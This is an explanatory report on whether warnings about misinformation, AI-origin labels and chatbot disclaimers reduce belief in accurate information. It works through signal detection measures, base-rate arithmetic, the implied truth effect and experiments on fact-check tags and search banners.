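# Do warnings about AI errors make people distrust accurate information?

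## What it means for a warning to backfire

Much of what people see online now comes with a warning. Social media companies label posts that fact-checkers have found to be false and videos made with AI. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT remind users that the answers may be wrong. Some of these notices are becoming legal requirements. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to inform users and to make AI-generated content identifiable (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026).

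A warning about errors is meant to stop people from believing false claims, but readers who see such warnings repeatedly may also come to doubt true ones. A warning backfires, in this sense, when it makes people believe accurate information less than they should. This is different from what psychologists call the "backfire effect", in which a correction makes someone hold the false belief more firmly. Researchers have looked for that effect and found little sign of it. A warning can reduce belief in false claims as intended and still do more harm than good by reducing belief in accurate information too.

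### The kinds of notice

A general warning tells people that errors are possible without saying which items are wrong. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook put a message with "tips for spotting fake news" at the top of users' feeds in April 2017 and again in May 2018. The message did not single out any post.

A specific label is a claim about one item, attached to that item. In December 2016, Facebook began tagging stories that fact-checkers had debunked. An experiment that imitated the tag used the wording "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers," according to Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*.

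An AI-origin label means that AI made or helped make an item. It doesn't indicate whether the item is accurate, though readers may well take it as a judgment on accuracy. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses the label "AI Info". According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling a wider range of video, audio and images in May 2024 if it detected standard technical markers of AI or the uploader disclosed using AI. Meta requires a label even on a realistic AI-generated video of people walking around an outdoor market.

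Chatbot disclaimers are general warnings about a system's own output, such as the familiar "ChatGPT can make mistakes". OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives a longer version, which describes ChatGPT as "not always right" and encourages users to verify important information elsewhere.

These notices differ in how much they help a reader distinguish accurate information from errors. A correct specific label does this for the reader. A general warning or a chatbot disclaimer leaves the reader to do it, perhaps with little information to judge by. An AI-origin label gives the reader some information about a particular item, but its value depends on whether AI-made items are in fact less accurate than others in the same place.

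### Four things that "less trust" can mean

When someone reports that a warning reduced trust, it pays to ask what exactly went down.

A warning may reduce belief in the item it labels. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2024) describes 21 experiments in which people who saw warning labels on false headlines believed those headlines 27.6% less than a control group did. Labels are meant to do this, and the effect is harmful only if the label is wrong.

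A warning may backfire by lowering belief in accurate items. In an experiment with 2,994 Americans, Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, while tags on individual headlines had no measurable effect on belief in untagged headlines. A spillover is an effect on items, sources or systems that a warning does not refer to, and the worry about backfiring is mainly about spillover onto accurate items.

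Trust in institutions is separate from belief in particular claims, since a person can doubt one headline without thinking any worse of journalists. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured belief in true claims and trust in seven institutions separately, and found that trust in the institutions mostly did not change. To say that the public no longer believes anything is to claim blanket distrust, meaning lasting doubt that extends to sources or institutions the warning did not concern. Lower headline ratings a few minutes after a warning are not enough to establish it.

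Finally, a warning may or may not change how people behave. In the MIT IDE experiments, willingness to share the false headlines fell by 24.6%, close to the fall in belief. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, the tags lowered belief but did not measurably change what people said they would share. The gap between belief and sharing can be large. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024), in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe a study in which American partisans distinguished true political information from false with high accuracy when asked what was true, but no better than chance when asked what they would share.

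With chatbots, the behaviour that matters is whether people act on the answer. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A user can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without checking. Nearly all the studies they review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. Over-reliance (accepting wrong AI advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) are both behaviours, so a survey question about trust in AI cannot show how common either is.

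### Measuring belief in true and false items

If an experiment shows people only false headlines and a warning lowers belief in them, researchers can't tell whether the warning helped people spot falsehoods or made them disbelieve whatever they saw. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) make this point in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. They recommend showing a mix of true and false items and measuring discernment, the gap between people's belief in the accurate items and their belief in the inaccurate ones. They also recommend looking at the two kinds of item separately, since different changes in belief can produce the same gap.

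General scepticism is a shift towards disbelieving all items, accurate and inaccurate alike. To separate it from a change in the ability to tell items apart, many researchers borrow signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first developed for studying perception. Let H be the share of true items that a person believes (the "hits") and F the share of false items that the person believes (the "false alarms"). Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the two standard measures:

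d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1.

It helps to imagine that every item gives the reader some impression of truthfulness. True items tend to give a stronger impression than false ones, but if the impressions from each group are plotted as a bell curve, the two curves overlap. The measure d′ is the distance between their peaks, and a d′ of zero means that the reader is guessing. The reader believes items whose impression is above some threshold, and the measure c, or response bias, is the position of that threshold. When c is zero, the reader rejects true items as often as they accept false ones. When c is positive, they reject true items more often than they accept false ones, so a warning that causes general scepticism raises c.

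In an invented example, people believe 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones before a warning, and 66% and 20% after it. Discernment rises from 40 to 46 percentage points. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ starts at 1.05 and c at 0. After the warning, the z values are 0.41 and −0.84, which puts d′ at 1.25 and c at 0.21. People have become better at telling true from false (higher d′) and more sceptical across the board (higher c). It would therefore be correct to report either that the warning improved discernment or that it made people doubt true news.

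A warning might instead change only c, the threshold for believing a headline. If d′ stays at 1.05 and c rises to 0.5, belief in true headlines drops from 70% to about 51%, and belief in false ones from 30% to about 15%. A study that used only false headlines would find that the warning halved belief in misinformation, but would miss the drop in belief in true headlines.

In studies that use rating scales instead of yes-or-no answers, many researchers subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones and call the result discernment. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that this number can change when discernment does not. Higham gives an example from his own marking. When he moved from Canada, where essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, he had to re-mark his first batch to bring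 the average down to about 62%, even though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

Higham and colleagues modelled raters on a seven-point scale to see how this affects a discernment score, keeping the two bell curves a fixed distance apart. The difference in average ratings was 1.00 when raters used the whole scale, 1.18 when they were stricter, and 2.18 when they mostly chose 1 or 7. Higham and colleagues recommend instead the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which barely changed across the three cases. It amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Another option is to convert the ratings to belief or disbelief before calculating d′ and c. The plan for a large reanalysis, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), counts ratings of 1 or 2 on a four-point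 scale as disbelief and ratings of 3 or 4 as belief.

The difference between the two measures has mattered in research on games that try to "inoculate" people by teaching the tricks behind fake news. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which these games made players more skeptical of all news but no better at telling true from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), which later pooled 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 people, found that inoculation did improve this ability and did not make people more inclined to disbelieve news in general. Data on false items alone could not have revealed this disagreement.

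### Why the share of false items matters

Whether the warning in the invented example helps depends on how many of the headlines people read are false. A judgement is correct when someone believes a true headline or disbelieves a false one. If half of the headlines are false, the warning raises the share of correct judgements from 70% to 73%. If only a tenth are false, it lowers the share from 70% to 67.4%. The people, the warning and the gain in discernment are the same in both cases.

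The break-even point is easy to derive. Let p be the share of items that are false, ΔT the fall in belief in true items and ΔF the fall in belief in false ones. The warning adds p × ΔF correct judgements per item and destroys (1 − p) × ΔT. It comes out ahead when

p > ΔT / (ΔT + ΔF)

In the example, ΔT is 4 points and ΔF is 10, so more than 4/14 of the items (about 28.6%) would have to be false.

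| Share of headlines that are false | Correct before the warning | Correct after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 70% | 67.4% |
| 28.6% | 70% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 70% | 73.0% |
| 66.7% | 70% | 75.3% |

The news people actually consume appears to belong near the top of this table. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, estimate that about 5% of it is misinformation. This estimate is rough because they class whole news sources as reliable or unreliable, leave out personal posts, group chats and memes, and use data mostly from the United States and Europe. But the true share would have to be several times higher to reach 28.6%.

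Acerbi and colleagues also simulated a population that accepts 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Their score was the share of all news that was reliable and accepted, minus the share that was misinformation and accepted. Eliminating belief in misinformation improved the score about as much as raising belief in reliable news by one percentage point. (Direct arithmetic on their starting figures gives closer to 1.6 points, which hardly changes the conclusion.) So even a general warning that eliminated belief in misinformation would do no net good on this score if it also lowered belief in reliable news by two percentage points.

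The comparison so far treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but they may not be. If believing a false item does k times as much harm as disbelieving a true one, the warning helps when k × p × ΔF is greater than (1 − p) × ΔT. If 10% of headlines are false, the example warning helps when k is above 3.6. If 5% are false, k has to be above 7.6.

Acerbi and colleagues think it unlikely that false items do enough extra harm to make up for their rarity. One reason is that a piece of reliable information could counter each piece of misinformation, so believing the reliable piece would do as much good as believing the false one would do harm. Guay and colleagues make the related point that disbelieving accurate reports that COVID-19 vaccines work can amount to believing that they don't. The argument seems strong for long-running public questions, where people meet the same facts many times.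 It is weaker for a fraudulent investment offer or a wrong drug dose, where a single mistaken belief can do the damage and no amount of accurate information about other subjects makes up for it.

Experiments tend to use a much larger share of false items than people see in daily life, which places them lower in the table. Clayton and colleagues showed each participant six false headlines and three true ones, and Puebla and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Higham and colleagues describe a test of one inoculation game in which seven of the nine posts were fake. Researchers need enough false items to measure anything. But with a mix like Clayton's, people given the example warning would judge 75.3% of items correctly, which would count as a clear success, even though the same warning would leave people worse off on an ordinary news feed.

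Reporting discernment instead does not solve the problem, because discernment weights true and false items equally, however many of each there are. Equal weighting suits a world where half of all items are false. Guay and colleagues suggest that researchers state their weights before running a study, and they mention the option of giving true content more weight because it is much more common.

The mix of true and false headlines may also change how participants judge them. People ordinarily accept most of what they read, which Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, relate to the fact that most of the information people encounter is true. Someone who meets two false headlines for every true one has reason to be suspicious before any warning appears. If the control group is already warier than ordinary readers, the experiment could miss part of a warning's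 effect on trusting people. It is hard to say how large this distortion is or whether it always runs in that direction.

The base-rate problem mainly affects notices that appear on everything. A label that appears only on false items doesn't affect trust in the other 95% of a news feed, unless its effects spill over to unlabelled items. For a chatbot, the relevant base rate is how often it gets that kind of question wrong, which can differ enormously between converting miles to kilometres and finding an obscure court case.

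### Calibrated trust

Lower trust is sometimes an improvement. Someone who is certain of every answer from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten is too confident, and a disclaimer that made them less certain would be working as intended. The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the reliability of the item or system.

A user can accept answers at a rate that matches the chatbot's accuracy and still make more mistakes than if they had accepted everything. Suppose the same user learns that a tenth of the answers are wrong and starts rejecting a tenth of them at random. They correctly accept 81% of all answers and correctly reject 1%, so 82% of their judgements are correct, compared with 90% if they had accepted every answer. They do worse because they cannot tell which answers to reject.

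The user can hold each answer with about 90% confidence and check the ones where a mistake would have serious consequences. In *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, Guigon, Geay and Charpentier (2026) argue for training people to estimate how plausible a claim is and match their confidence to the uncertainty, as well as to detect falsehoods. A general warning might help if it lowers confidence to the right level and prompts a check, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

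## General warnings on news feeds and search pages

In May 2017, a month after Facebook first showed users its tips for spotting fake news, Clayton and colleagues tested a similar message on Americans recruited online and compared it with fact-check tags on individual headlines.

### A warning modelled on Facebook's

Some participants in the experiment saw a message warning them about misleading articles, with advice on identifying false information, while others saw an image of the same design with innocuous instructions. Both sets of participants also saw false headlines in one of three forms: with no tags, with tags reading "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" (two American fact-checking organisations), or with tags reading "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Combining the two messages with the three kinds of tagging gave six groups of about 400 to 470 people each. A seventh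 group of 433 people saw no message or headlines and only rated the claims.

Everyone in the six main groups saw the same nine headlines, laid out like Facebook posts but without the news outlet's name. The three true headlines reported that Donald Trump had ordered airstrikes in Syria, that Neil Gorsuch had joined the Supreme Court, and that Trump had questioned why the Civil War had to happen. Of the six false headlines, three favoured Trump, such as a claim that he had sent his own plane to transport 200 stranded Marines, and three were against him, such as a claim that he had plagiarised *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech. In the groups that saw tags, four of the six false headlines carried a tag. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

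With no warning or tags, the false headlines had an average accuracy rating of 1.96. The general warning alone lowered this to 1.90, the "Disputed" tag to 1.73 and the "Rated false" tag to 1.62. The share of people who accepted a false headline as at least somewhat accurate fell from 29% with no tag to 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false".

The comparison for true headlines uses the paper's regression estimates, which differ slightly from the raw averages because they adjust for differences between headlines.

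| Notice | Change in rating of false headlines | Change in rating of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 (tagged headlines) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 (tagged headlines) | +0.03 (not significant) |

The general warning lowered ratings of true headlines more than ratings of false ones, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The false headlines also had less room to fall, because their ratings started less than a point above the bottom of the scale, while the true ones averaged about 3.3. The safest reading is that the warning lowered all ratings by about a tenth of a point. This looks like general scepticism, with no sign that people became better at telling true from false.

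A drop of a tenth of a point is small, but on a real news feed nearly all of it would fall on true stories. By the break-even formula, the gain from a 0.08 drop on false headlines outweighs the loss from a 0.12 drop on true ones only if more than 60% of headlines are false, as two-thirds were in the experiment. The formula is for yes-or-no judgements, so it is only a rough guide for ratings. If 5% of headlines are false, the total loss is almost 30 times the total gain, or 19 times if the two drops were really the same size.

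The effect on less familiar true news could be larger. Two of the true headlines were about some of the biggest stories of the previous month, and 92.5% of participants rated the one about Syria as somewhat or very accurate. People who remember the airstrikes have little reason to doubt a headline about them, even after a warning, but they can't check a report about something they have never heard of against their memory. Participants had also just rated a list of political claims, including a rumour that the Pope had endorsed Trump, so even those who got no warning may already have been wary.

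The warning lowered ratings of true headlines mainly among people who saw it without any tags. Adding up the paper's estimates, the warning changed those ratings by −0.12 when there were no tags, by −0.03 alongside "Disputed" tags and by +0.02 alongside "Rated false" tags. Perhaps people who can see which stories fact-checkers have rejected are less suspicious of the others. This pattern wasn't one of the paper's predictions, and only the difference for "Rated false" tags was statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. It would be worth testing properly because Facebook's users were in a similar position in April 2017, when the tips appeared while the company was still tagging stories as "Disputed".

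Clayton and colleagues suggest two reasons why a warning about false news might reduce belief in true news. The warning may make people think about misleading information, so they trust any article on social media less. Or people may overcorrect, as some eyewitnesses do in memory experiments when they are warned about misinformation and then identify fewer true details than witnesses who received no warning. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also measured belief only once, in the same survey as the warning, so it can't show whether the doubt lasted.

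### Banners above search results

False information might reduce trust in accurate information even without a warning. Someone who notices one bad search result may start to doubt the good ones around it, and a warning would then add to existing distrust. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 3,196 Americans.

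The researchers built search pages that looked like Google's, each with a question about COVID-19 and ten results. Some participants saw ten accurate results, while others saw pages where misinformation replaced one of the top three. Participants clicked the result they would use to answer the question. The page then reappeared with one result highlighted, and they rated how confident they were that it was trustworthy, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). If misinformation makes people distrust the results around it, accurate results should get lower ratings on the pages that contain it.

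The researchers made the task harder over time. In January 2022 they used questions about vaccine safety for children. In April they kept the text of the results but replaced the websites' names with ones that few people recognised. In August they switched to questions on which medical sources disagreed at the time, such as whether wearing two masks was worthwhile. Average trust in accurate results went from 3.41 to 2.81 to 2.55, though the experiments used different people and the wording of the trust question changed after January.

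Misinformation did not measurably lower trust in the accurate results in any of the experiments, whether those results appeared above or below it. People had no trouble recognising the false results. Only 2.6% of those who saw one clicked on it, and on average they rated false results 1.56 points below accurate ones.

This is reassuring about blatant falsehoods, but a more plausible one, which leaves readers unsure which result to believe, might well do more harm to the accurate results around it. Some of the falsehoods tested were very blatant. One of the invented results for the August experiment claimed that COVID-19 was a hoax. In the January experiment, 85% of participants supported vaccination, so they were unlikely to find anti-vaccine claims convincing.

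The August experiment also tested warnings. About 400 people saw no banner, about 400 saw a banner Google was using at the time, saying that the results were changing quickly, and about 400 saw a banner written by the researchers, saying that the reputations of the sources were unknown. Both banners had the same smaller text underneath, saying that it can take time for results from reliable sources to appear.

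Accurate results received an average rating of 2.72 with no banner and 2.47 with the "source reputation" banner. That drop is 6% of the rating scale's range, compared with 4% in Clayton's experiment. Google's banner had no measurable effect.

The "source reputation" banner made people trust accurate information less, but it isn't clear whether it also made them trust misinformation less. Trust in the false results fell by a similar amount, but too few people rated them to rule out chance, and the ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale. If the drop really was the same for both, the banner made people more sceptical in general.

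Users usually click more on results at the top of the page, but those who saw the "source reputation" banner did so less than those who saw Google's. Williams-Ceci and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, and suggest that the banner may have encouraged people to consider more of the page. The evidence is weak, because neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no banner.

### What the wording might explain

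Since the smaller text was the same on both banners, the difference must lie in the main message, if it isn't chance.

Google's message was about the topic, so a reader could accept that the results were changing quickly and still think those on the page were the best currently available. The researchers' message was about the sources of the results and made no exceptions, so a reader who took it literally had no reason to exempt the accurate ones. Williams-Ceci and colleagues acknowledge that trusting every result less might be a rational response to a warning about "sources" in the plural.

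The banner was also fairly accurate in this experiment. The researchers deliberately attached unfamiliar website names to all the results, so participants did not know the sources' reputations. On an ordinary search page, some results would come from a national health service or a well-known hospital, and the same banner would be wrong about them. Readers might then ignore the banner or start to doubt institutions they had good reason to trust, but the experiment did not test this.

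Some of the drop may also simply reflect participants repeating the banner's description of the source, without changing their minds about whether the information was true. The trust question in August asked how confident they were that the information came "from a trustworthy source". The "source reputation" banner comes close to giving an answer, while Google's banner barely addresses the source's trustworthiness. Participants' ratings of accuracy and trustworthiness were closely correlated (0.84), which suggests that the distinction meant little to most of them, but an experiment that used accuracy as its main outcome would be a better test.

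If the explanation about sources is right, designers should avoid casting doubt on a whole page when the problem is narrower. Adding advice may not prevent the damage, because the warning in Clayton's experiment came with advice and still lowered belief in true headlines.

### The case for specific labels

In Clayton's experiment, the "Disputed" tag lowered belief in a false headline three times as much as the general warning did, and "Rated false" about four times as much. "Rated false" may have worked better because "Disputed" leaves open who is right. Neither tag measurably lowered belief in true headlines. Adding the general warning to the tags did not lower belief in false headlines any further.

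Clayton's data gave some reason to doubt that labels persuade only people who trust fact-checkers. People who approved of Trump trusted fact-checkers about half a point less, on a four-point scale, than people who disapproved of him, yet the tags lowered belief in pro-Trump headlines by about the same amount in both groups. This matters because the people most exposed to false news may be the least likely to trust fact-checkers, and some researchers feared that a label would make them believe the headline even more.

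Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT examined the objection more thoroughly in 21 experiments, described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). They first gave 1,000 social media users an eight-item questionnaire about trust in fact-checkers. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and Republicans who knew more about the news or scored higher on analytic thinking trusted them even less. In the experiments, 14,133 people each saw between 12 and 36 true and false headlines. Participants judged how accurate the headlines were in 10 experiments and said whether they would share them in the other 11. In the treatment groups, most of the false headlines carried a warning label.

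Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and willingness to share them by 16.7%. The reduction in belief was a little under half of that across all participants, and the reduction in sharing was about two-thirds. So distrust makes the labels considerably less effective, but it doesn't reverse their effect.

Martel and Rand offer explanations for why people follow the advice of fact-checkers they say they distrust. Some may trust fact-checkers' skill but object to how they choose what to check. Republicans may partly be expressing loyalty to their side when they say in surveys that they distrust fact-checkers. A label may also prompt people to look at the headline again and notice other signs that it is false, which doesn't require trusting the fact-checker.

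The brief concludes that worries about labels backfiring among people who distrust fact-checkers are probably overstated, but its figures are for false headlines. Evidence that labels don't affect belief in true headlines has to come from other studies, such as Clayton's experiment.

Who issues a label seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which labels from fact-checkers did more to deter people from sharing false stories than labels from news media, the public or AI. Explanations may also help. In an experiment in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in different kinds of fact-check from 0 to 1. Notes from other users that explained why a post was misleading averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a simple flag from experts and 0.57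 for a simple flag from users. These ratings measure trust in the fact-check, which isn't the same as disbelief in the post.

*Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, offers some non-experimental evidence. It cites Meta's figures showing that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a labelled post decide not to when they see the warning. This can't be read as the effect of the label, since some of those users might have changed their minds if they had simply been asked to confirm.

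### What Google, X and Meta show users

Google's "changing quickly" banner is a general warning, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues described it as still in use in their 2024 paper. X and Meta rely on notices attached to individual posts, but in the United States these no longer look much like the tags Clayton tested.

X uses Community Notes, short comments by volunteers that add context to a post. A note appears publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other both rate it as helpful. This requirement is meant to keep out partisan notes, but it also keeps out most other notes. X publishes only about 10% of the notes that volunteers write, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports a finding by the think tank Demos that users mostly could not see the notes during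 the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. On other misleading posts, American users may see a note, but no longer a professional fact-checker's label.

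Outside the United States, Meta still works with fact-checkers, whose judgements can lead to a label on a post. Meta renewed their contracts for 2026 but cut the funding, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. For now, the public there can't see the notes, and the fact-checkers continue their work (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). Meta hopes that notes will eventually replace the fact-checking programme there but has given no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board objects to the replacement, partly because the notes often rely on professional fact-checks.

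The results of experiments on fact-check tags may not apply to the Community Notes that Americans now see, because a "Rated false" tag gives a verdict, whereas a note may only add context. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that volunteers behave differently from professional fact-checkers. A note that supplies background without calling a post false might reduce belief in the post less than a tag would, or it might lead readers to doubt a post that is accurate but incomplete.

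Notes are also much rarer than the labels in experiments. Clayton and colleagues tagged two-thirds of their false headlines. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. According to Meta's own figures, reported by Mündges, more than 1.4 million volunteers had produced over 50,000 notes in about a year and a half, and more than 200 million people in the United States saw at least one in July 2026. These figures don't show how many false posts went without a note.

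## Labels on the wrong items and missing labels

Every tag in Clayton's experiment was correct, because the researchers tagged only headlines that fact-checkers had found false. Labellers outside the laboratory mistakenly label some items that are accurate or genuine, and they miss some that are false or fake.

When genuine items far outnumber fakes, even a fairly accurate labeller can put more than half of its labels on genuine items. Suppose a platform carries 500 fake items and 9,500 genuine ones, and its labeller catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly labels 5% of the genuine items. It would place 400 correct labels and 475 wrong ones.

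The other 9,125 items have no label, and only 100 of them are fake. Fakes are 5% of all the items but 1.1% of the unlabelled ones, so a rational reader who knows the labeller's record should trust unlabelled items a little more than before. The same reader should trust a labelled item much less, but shouldn't dismiss it, since it is slightly more likely to be genuine than fake.

Someone who trusts every label and believes all unlabeled items makes 575 mistakes (475 genuine items disbelieved and 100 fakes believed), compared with 500 for someone who ignores the labels and believes everything. Following the labels is better only if believing a fake does at least 1.2 times as much harm as disbelieving a genuine item.

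### Warnings on accurate information

The 475 genuine items are at risk from the tainted truth effect, in which people believe accurate information less after someone wrongly calls it inaccurate. Psychologists who study eyewitness memory named the effect in 2007.

In April 2017, a group of political scientists looked for the effect in political news. They told 434 American adults that the study was about colour and memory, and showed them a four-minute recording of three members of Congress giving short speeches about health care, a United Nations resolution on Israeli settlements, and the New York subway. After some unrelated questions, participants read an invented news article about the speeches. One version was vague, another gave 20 details accurately, and a third got 11 of them wrong. Some readers of each version then saw a warning that part of the article was inaccurate. Everyone then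 took a multiple-choice test on what they had seen in the recording.

The warning helped somewhat with the article that did contain errors. Readers gave the article's false detail as their answer 33% of the time without the warning and 25% of the time after it. They answered the same questions correctly 46% of the time without the warning and 52% after it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

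The warning was invalid for the accurate article, and it did about as much harm. Correct answers fell by 8.4 percentage points on one set of nine details and by 4.9 points on the other eleven, although only the first drop was statistically significant. Readers chose "none of the answers are correct" roughly 15% of the time, up from 7%, so the warning seems to have left some of them unsure what they had seen.

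Still, the warned readers scored higher than people who had read the vague article. An accurate article raised scores by about 16 points, and the invalid warning reduced that gain by between a third and a half.

Participants also rated the article on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. The warning lowered these ratings by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale for the vague article, and the drops for the other two versions were not significantly different. A wrong warning therefore lowered the ratings about as much as a correct one, as one would expect, since readers had no easy way to check it.

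The test measured memory of a recording, which differs somewhat from belief in a news story. Participants had seen the speeches themselves, so they could partly resist a wrong warning, while most readers of a news story have only the story. But the warning came from the researchers, with no named source, and participants may have trusted it more than they would a label on social media.

Wrong warnings can also be deliberate. Donald Trump, for example, has often called critical coverage "fake news". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously applied misinformation labels made authentic content less credible.

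### "Made with AI" on real photographs

In 2024, Meta's AI label, which at first read "Made with AI", mistakenly appeared on photographers' work. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the website PetaPixel in which editing a "tiny speck" of a photograph with an AI tool in Photoshop triggered the label. According to *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*, the former White House photographer Pete Souza found it on a 40-year-old film photograph from a basketball game. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool and the way he had flattened the image had triggered it.

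Some retouching tools added the technical markers that Meta relied on, even when the edits were minor. In a case study for the organisation Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the company reports that the labels on lightly edited content surprised many creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for details. The new label was harder to call wrong but less informative, because it covered both retouched photographs and wholly invented scenes.

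The photographers' complaints show that the labels were misleading, but not that viewers believed the photographs any less. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found that people who saw an AI label on a political image thought humans had played a smaller part in making it, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change how truthful people thought the images were. A wrong AI label may therefore mislead people about how a picture was made without making them doubt what it shows.

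Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labelling mistakes directly in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged whether the claims in social media posts were true. Each post had an AI-generated or human-made image, and both kinds of image appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on all the AI images. A third saw the label on some human-made images, while some AI images had none.

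If wrong labels taint true claims, people in the third group should have been more likely to reject true claims with human-made images. They were, but by so little that it could be chance. Few of the posts carried a wrong label, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that wrong AI labels lower belief in accurate posts is thus weaker than the evidence for wrong warnings about accuracy, at least where images are concerned. (Text may be different, since Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels reduced trust even in headlines written by people.)

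### What a missing label tells the reader

If some false headlines carry warnings, a reader may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed that it can follow from sound reasoning, using a Bayesian model of how someone would update their beliefs if they followed the rules of probability.

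The reader in the model starts with beliefs about the probability t that a headline is true, the probability q that fact-checkers have checked it, and the probability e that they reach the wrong verdict if they do. A headline gets a warning only if fact-checkers have checked it and judged it false, which happens with probability q(1 − e) if the headline is false and qe if it is true.

The chance of having no warning is therefore 1 − q(1 − e) for a false headline and 1 − qe for a true one. The second number is larger as long as fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief in a headline with no warning should be:

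P(true | no warning) = t(1 − qe) / [t(1 − qe) + (1 − t)(1 − q(1 − e))]

Suppose a reader thinks that half of headlines are true, and that fact-checkers have checked half of all headlines and got 10% of their verdicts wrong. Then 95% of true headlines and 55% of false ones have no warning. The reader's belief in a headline with no warning should rise from 50% to 63%, and belief in a headline with a warning should fall to 10%. If the reader thinks fact-checkers have checked only 5% of headlines, belief in a headline with no warning should rise only to 51%.

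Warnings can raise average belief in false headlines if readers overestimate how many headlines fact-checkers check. If fact-checkers check 5% of headlines and readers know it, average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to 49%, because the large drop for the few with warnings outweighs the small rise for the rest. If fact-checkers still check 5% but readers think they check 50%, average belief rises to 61%, even though readers are reasoning correctly from what they believe.

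Under the model, one remedy is to also mark the headlines that fact-checkers have found to be true. An unmarked headline is then one that nobody has checked, so the missing mark is not evidence of whether it is true, and belief in it should return to 50%. This assumes that fact-checkers are as likely to check true headlines as false ones. In practice they probably look for suspicious claims, in which case an unmarked headline would still be slightly more likely to be true than false.

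### Two experiments on untagged headlines

Pennycook and colleagues first tested the model on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. In the warning group, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

False headlines with the tag averaged 0.187, compared with 0.220 in the group that saw no tags. In the warning group, untagged false headlines averaged 0.229, and true headlines averaged 0.542, compared with 0.530 in the group that saw no tags. The implied truth effect was about a third the size of the warning's direct effect (0.011 against 0.032). When the researchers asked some of the warning group what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

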